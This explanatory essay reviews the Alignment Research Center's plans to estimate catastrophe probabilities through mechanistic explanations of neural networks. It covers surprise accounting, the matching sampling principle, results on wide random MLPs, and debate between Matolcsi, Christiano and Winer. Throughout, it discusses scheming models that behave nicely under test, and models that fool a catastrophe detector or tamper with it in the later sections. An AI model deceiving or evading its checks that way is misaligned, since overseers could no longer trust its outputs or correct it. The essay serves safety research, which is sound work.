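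A catastrophe detector, C, might help developers decide which parts of a model, M, to explain. They could treat M and C as one system and ask why it so rarely outputs 1. They would then focus on the parts of M that affect the output. But according to Matolcsi, ARC had no actual plan for tracing the output back through C to those parts.

### "Obama" after "Barack"

Some facts about a model's behaviour have no explanation inside the model. GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because those words appeared together in its training data. A full explanation would have to include events outside the model, such as the 2008 election and what led to it. Matolcsi calls such facts empirical regularities. An explanation of the model has to treat them as axioms.

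It is hard to decide what else to take as given. In every test, the model behaves nicely when asked to, which also looks like a regularity. If an explanation could take this as an axiom, it could leave out the reason for the nice behaviour, and the estimated chance of a catastrophe would be close to zero for both an honest model and a scheming one. Surprise accounting also leaves open what an explanation may take as given.

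A commenter who defended ARC's plan compared it to gradient descent, the procedure of small corrections that trains a network. One could raise the same objection to ordinary training. A network has too few parameters to memorise that apples fall, that pears fall and so on for every object, so it has to learn a general rule about falling. But it has to memorise that "Obama" follows "Barack". Training the network to lower its loss determines which facts it memorises and which it derives, without anyone specifying them. The commenter hoped that a suitable loss for explanations would work the same way, so that an explanation took a fact as given only if the model did. Deception is intentional by definition, so a deceptive model does not take its own deception as given, and the explanation would have to account for it.

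Matolcsi was not persuaded, because a preference for simplicity does not necessarily get rid of scheming. If training roughly favours simple models that fit the data, it is not surprising that the trained model divides its capacity sensibly. But the search for explanations would have to do everything that training does and also reliably explain scheming when neither performance nor simplicity requires it. Matolcsi did not see what kind of preference could achieve that.

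The analogy seems to assume what is in question. It shows that a search can sort facts well when the sorting affects its score, but the worry is about a mechanism that does not affect the score.

Matolcsi raised a related difficulty about inputs. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sample prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together about 8 times in a trillion. If they always occur together, the rate is 25 million times higher. How often they occur together depends on the people who write the prompts, so no one could learn it by studying the model.

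ARC responded that an estimate only needs to be as good as what the model itself "knows". If the model's weights reflect a link between untruth and unkindness, the explanation should include it. After more than a year at ARC, Matolcsi still could not say what "knows" means here. If it refers to a probability that a scheming model explicitly considers when planning a coup, extracting that number looks like the original problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. Matolcsi also doubted that anyone could estimate, for example, how often ChatGPT, given ten random dictionary words, would write a reply of at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you".

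### One explanation about as large as the model

Christiano replied to these objections in 2026, after returning to ARC, and said the plan had changed. In 2025, ARC had expected to treat some logical facts, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns, as regularities that need no explanation. That was worrying because "the model tells the truth" might then need no explanation either. ARC now wants to explain everything in a purely computational system, meaning one in which the program and its inputs are both exactly defined. For example, if losing its queen makes a chess program 96.2% less likely to win against a particular opponent, ARC should be able to derive that figure more accurately than someone who just plays out many games.

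The other change is to the guesser, which Christiano now describes as a family of estimators G_m(X | Π), where m is the amount of computation the estimator may use. If the quantity X comes from a random network, the explanation Π can be empty. If the network has learned something, a single Π about as large as the network describes what it has learned in enough detail to answer typical questions about it. A very specific question that takes n bits to state might need another n bits of explanation.

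*Competing with sampling* gives an example of what Π and G each contribute. A circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on about 49% of its inputs, although a simple argument gives 50%. Suppose only the first ten bits affect the output, and by chance the circuit outputs 1 on slightly fewer than half of their 1,024 combinations. Π includes the fact that the other 90 bits make no difference, but not the 49% figure, which has no explanation. Given enough computing time, G finds that figure by checking all 1,024 combinations. Otherwise, it checks as many as it can and treats the rest as evenly split.

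Christiano concludes that ARC no longer needs anything like capacity allocation to explain a computational system. Nobody has to choose which questions Π should cover, because Π describes all the structure the model has learned. In a comment on *Returning to ARC*, he distinguishes this structure from an exponential amount of unstructured detail in the model's behaviour. An estimator would capture that detail more finely as it used more computation.

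Real training data still contains regularities that nobody can derive. Christiano proposes to learn simple facts about the data, take them as given, and derive the model's behaviour from them. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a simple fact, which takes up very few of a model's parameters. "This model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, because stating it requires specifying the model. A search for simple facts would not choose it. Similarly, an explanation of why a model does well with a calculator could take it as given that the calculator gives correct results.

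In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Mike Winer argues for treating the data and the model differently. Training has adjusted the model's parameters to make the model look good to its developers, and possibly to fool them. Nobody has adjusted the world this way, unless someone has tampered with the data. Developers can therefore learn about the data from samples, as long as they do not rely on samples to understand the model.

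This is a good answer to the question of where to draw the line, but it works only if the facts about the data stay separate from the description of the model. Once the model's weights are available, "this model behaves nicely" becomes a short statement. A capacity problem also remains in deciding which facts about the data to learn. Christiano wants to learn roughly the ones that the model learned. He is fairly confident that ARC can make this work, but it is not ARC's main focus. Matolcsi said he no longer followed the work closely enough to respond.

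### The matching sampling principle

ARC's present research rests on a claim it calls the matching sampling principle. Roughly, it states that for any type of network there is a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well as sampling, given a suitable explanation of the particular network. For any tolerance ε, the estimator has to meet three conditions:

1. It takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
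2. Its average squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what sampling would achieve with that many runs.
3. It is mechanistic, so it never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour.

The explanation can be no longer than a fixed multiple of the network's length. To prevent the explanation from simply stating the answer, the principle requires the estimator to do well on a question chosen at random from a range of questions about the network. In a more practical version, a second process builds the explanation during training and takes about as long as the training. ARC thinks avoiding a catastrophe would justify even doubling the cost of training.

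An estimator can match the accuracy of sampling and still miss rare catastrophes. Suppose it has time for a million runs, so that ε² is one in a million, and the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. The variance is then also about one in a billion, so the second condition allows a squared error of about 10^−15. An estimator that always returns zero has a squared error of only 10^−18, well within that limit. Returning zero meets the condition whenever the catastrophe is too rare for sampling to find. The same explanation must also work with much larger computing budgets, which makes it harder to omit the harmful mechanism altogether. But the estimator can still leave that mechanism out of its calculation when the budget is small.

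ARC thinks that an estimator that matches sampling on every network would do far better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained networks. This expectation goes beyond the principle itself, and the estimator would help with rare catastrophes only if it is correct.

#### Describing what a network has learned

Nobody yet knows how to write down a network's structure. Winer's best guess is that the description should be a kind of compression. Description length is greatest for random weights, which have no structure, so it is not quite the right measure. A related measure, sophistication, counts only the part of the description that captures a pattern and leaves out bits that look random. A random string has almost no sophistication, because "it's random" describes everything important about it.

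Running time also matters. A short program containing the rules of some board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed could in principle produce AlphaZero, which learned those games by playing against itself. But that program takes a very long time to run, so it is little help in predicting what AlphaZero will do. Winer suggests the explanation might need a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before. He calls these ideas half-baked and says ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example.

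If compression works, it would largely remove the conflict between simple explanations and complete ones. Surprise accounting leaves out a harmful branch that never ran in training, but compression scores a description on how well it reproduces the weights, which include that branch. Suppose the branch takes up 5,000 bits of the network and a 200-bit description is enough to reconstruct it. Including that description saves 4,800 bits, so the simplest account of the network includes the harmful branch. This would not work if the search could find no pattern in the branch's weights, which is another reason to watch them form during training.

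Monitoring a model from the start of training could be difficult in practice, because a company might build its new models by further training an old one that nobody monitored. Matolcsi recalls that ARC thought this could make its plans unworkable, and that it might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

#### Results so far

ARC's main success is with random networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) describes a way to estimate the average output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple kind of network, without running it. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the averages, variances and more complicated correlations of each layer's values from those of the layer before. For wide networks, it is more accurate than sampling. The theorem behind it, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more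 efficiently than sampling* (2026), concerns the average error over random weights as the network's width grows, so it guarantees nothing about a particular trained network. Parulekar and Liu note that the method can also do better than sampling on rare events in wide random networks.

Hilton compares the project to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, and the inductive step is to keep track of the structure that training adds. He expects the inductive step to be much harder. In late 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with two layers of weights, where training changes only the second layer. It has also set up a public contest to improve its methods for random networks. As of 12 November 2026, ARC's blog had no post newer than Winer's from June, and none of its posts reported an explanation of a trained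 language model.

### How much ARC still needs the conjecture

Most of the 2026 programme does not need simple explanations to leave out harmful behaviour. Winer lists four necessary ingredients: estimators, a way to describe learned structure, a way to handle real data, and a definition of good behaviour to train towards. The first two work better the more completely they capture the model. If ARC had them, it could estimate how often a model would set off the catastrophe detector, even if simple explanations did not leave out harmful behaviour.

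The conjecture becomes necessary again if a model can fool the detector. A model that is smarter than C might find a catastrophic output that C labels as safe, just as a robber might doctor the cameras in the vault. Even a perfect estimate of C's verdicts would then be misleading. A footnote in *Competing with sampling* gives ARC's answer, which is to add an anomaly detector A. A(x) is 1 if C labels the output as safe for an unusual reason. Training would then minimise:

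average of max{C(M(x)), A(x)} over D

The model would have to avoid both visible catastrophes and outputs that look safe for the wrong reasons. This again relies fully on the detection reading. If that reading is false, C and A can both give 0 for tampering, and training may reinforce the tampering. False alarms would also do more damage here than in monitoring, because training would discourage any new but harmless behaviour that A flagged.

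ARC plans to make C so robust that a model could fool it only by deliberately working out how. This makes the conjecture easier to satisfy, because a deliberate plan is more likely to involve a mechanism that played no part in C's usual verdicts. That reasoning doesn't apply to a model that has been making such plans all along.

Winer marks anomaly detection as optional, but Christiano gives it a larger role in the long run. In *Returning to ARC*, he writes that explanations of the patterns people observe should help define training objectives in terms of what causes those patterns. ARC has not spent much time on this recently because he expects finding explanations at all to be the main bottleneck.

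Working on explanations first makes sense, since nobody can test the conjecture without them. But "optional" is accurate only for dangers that C can detect. As models become better at deceiving whatever checks them, more of the danger will come from outputs that C labels as safe, and ARC has no other proposal for detecting those.

Christiano gives ARC a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals, which are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, extend the methods to real-world data, and make estimates good enough to answer questions that sampling cannot. This is not an estimate of whether the conjecture is true, because all three goals could be achieved even if simple explanations of good behaviour also covered tampering. Matolcsi recalls that people at ARC usually gave the ambitious plans a 10–20% chance, but puts the chance at roughly zero. Christiano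 thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant chance that it will find out within 6 to 12 months.
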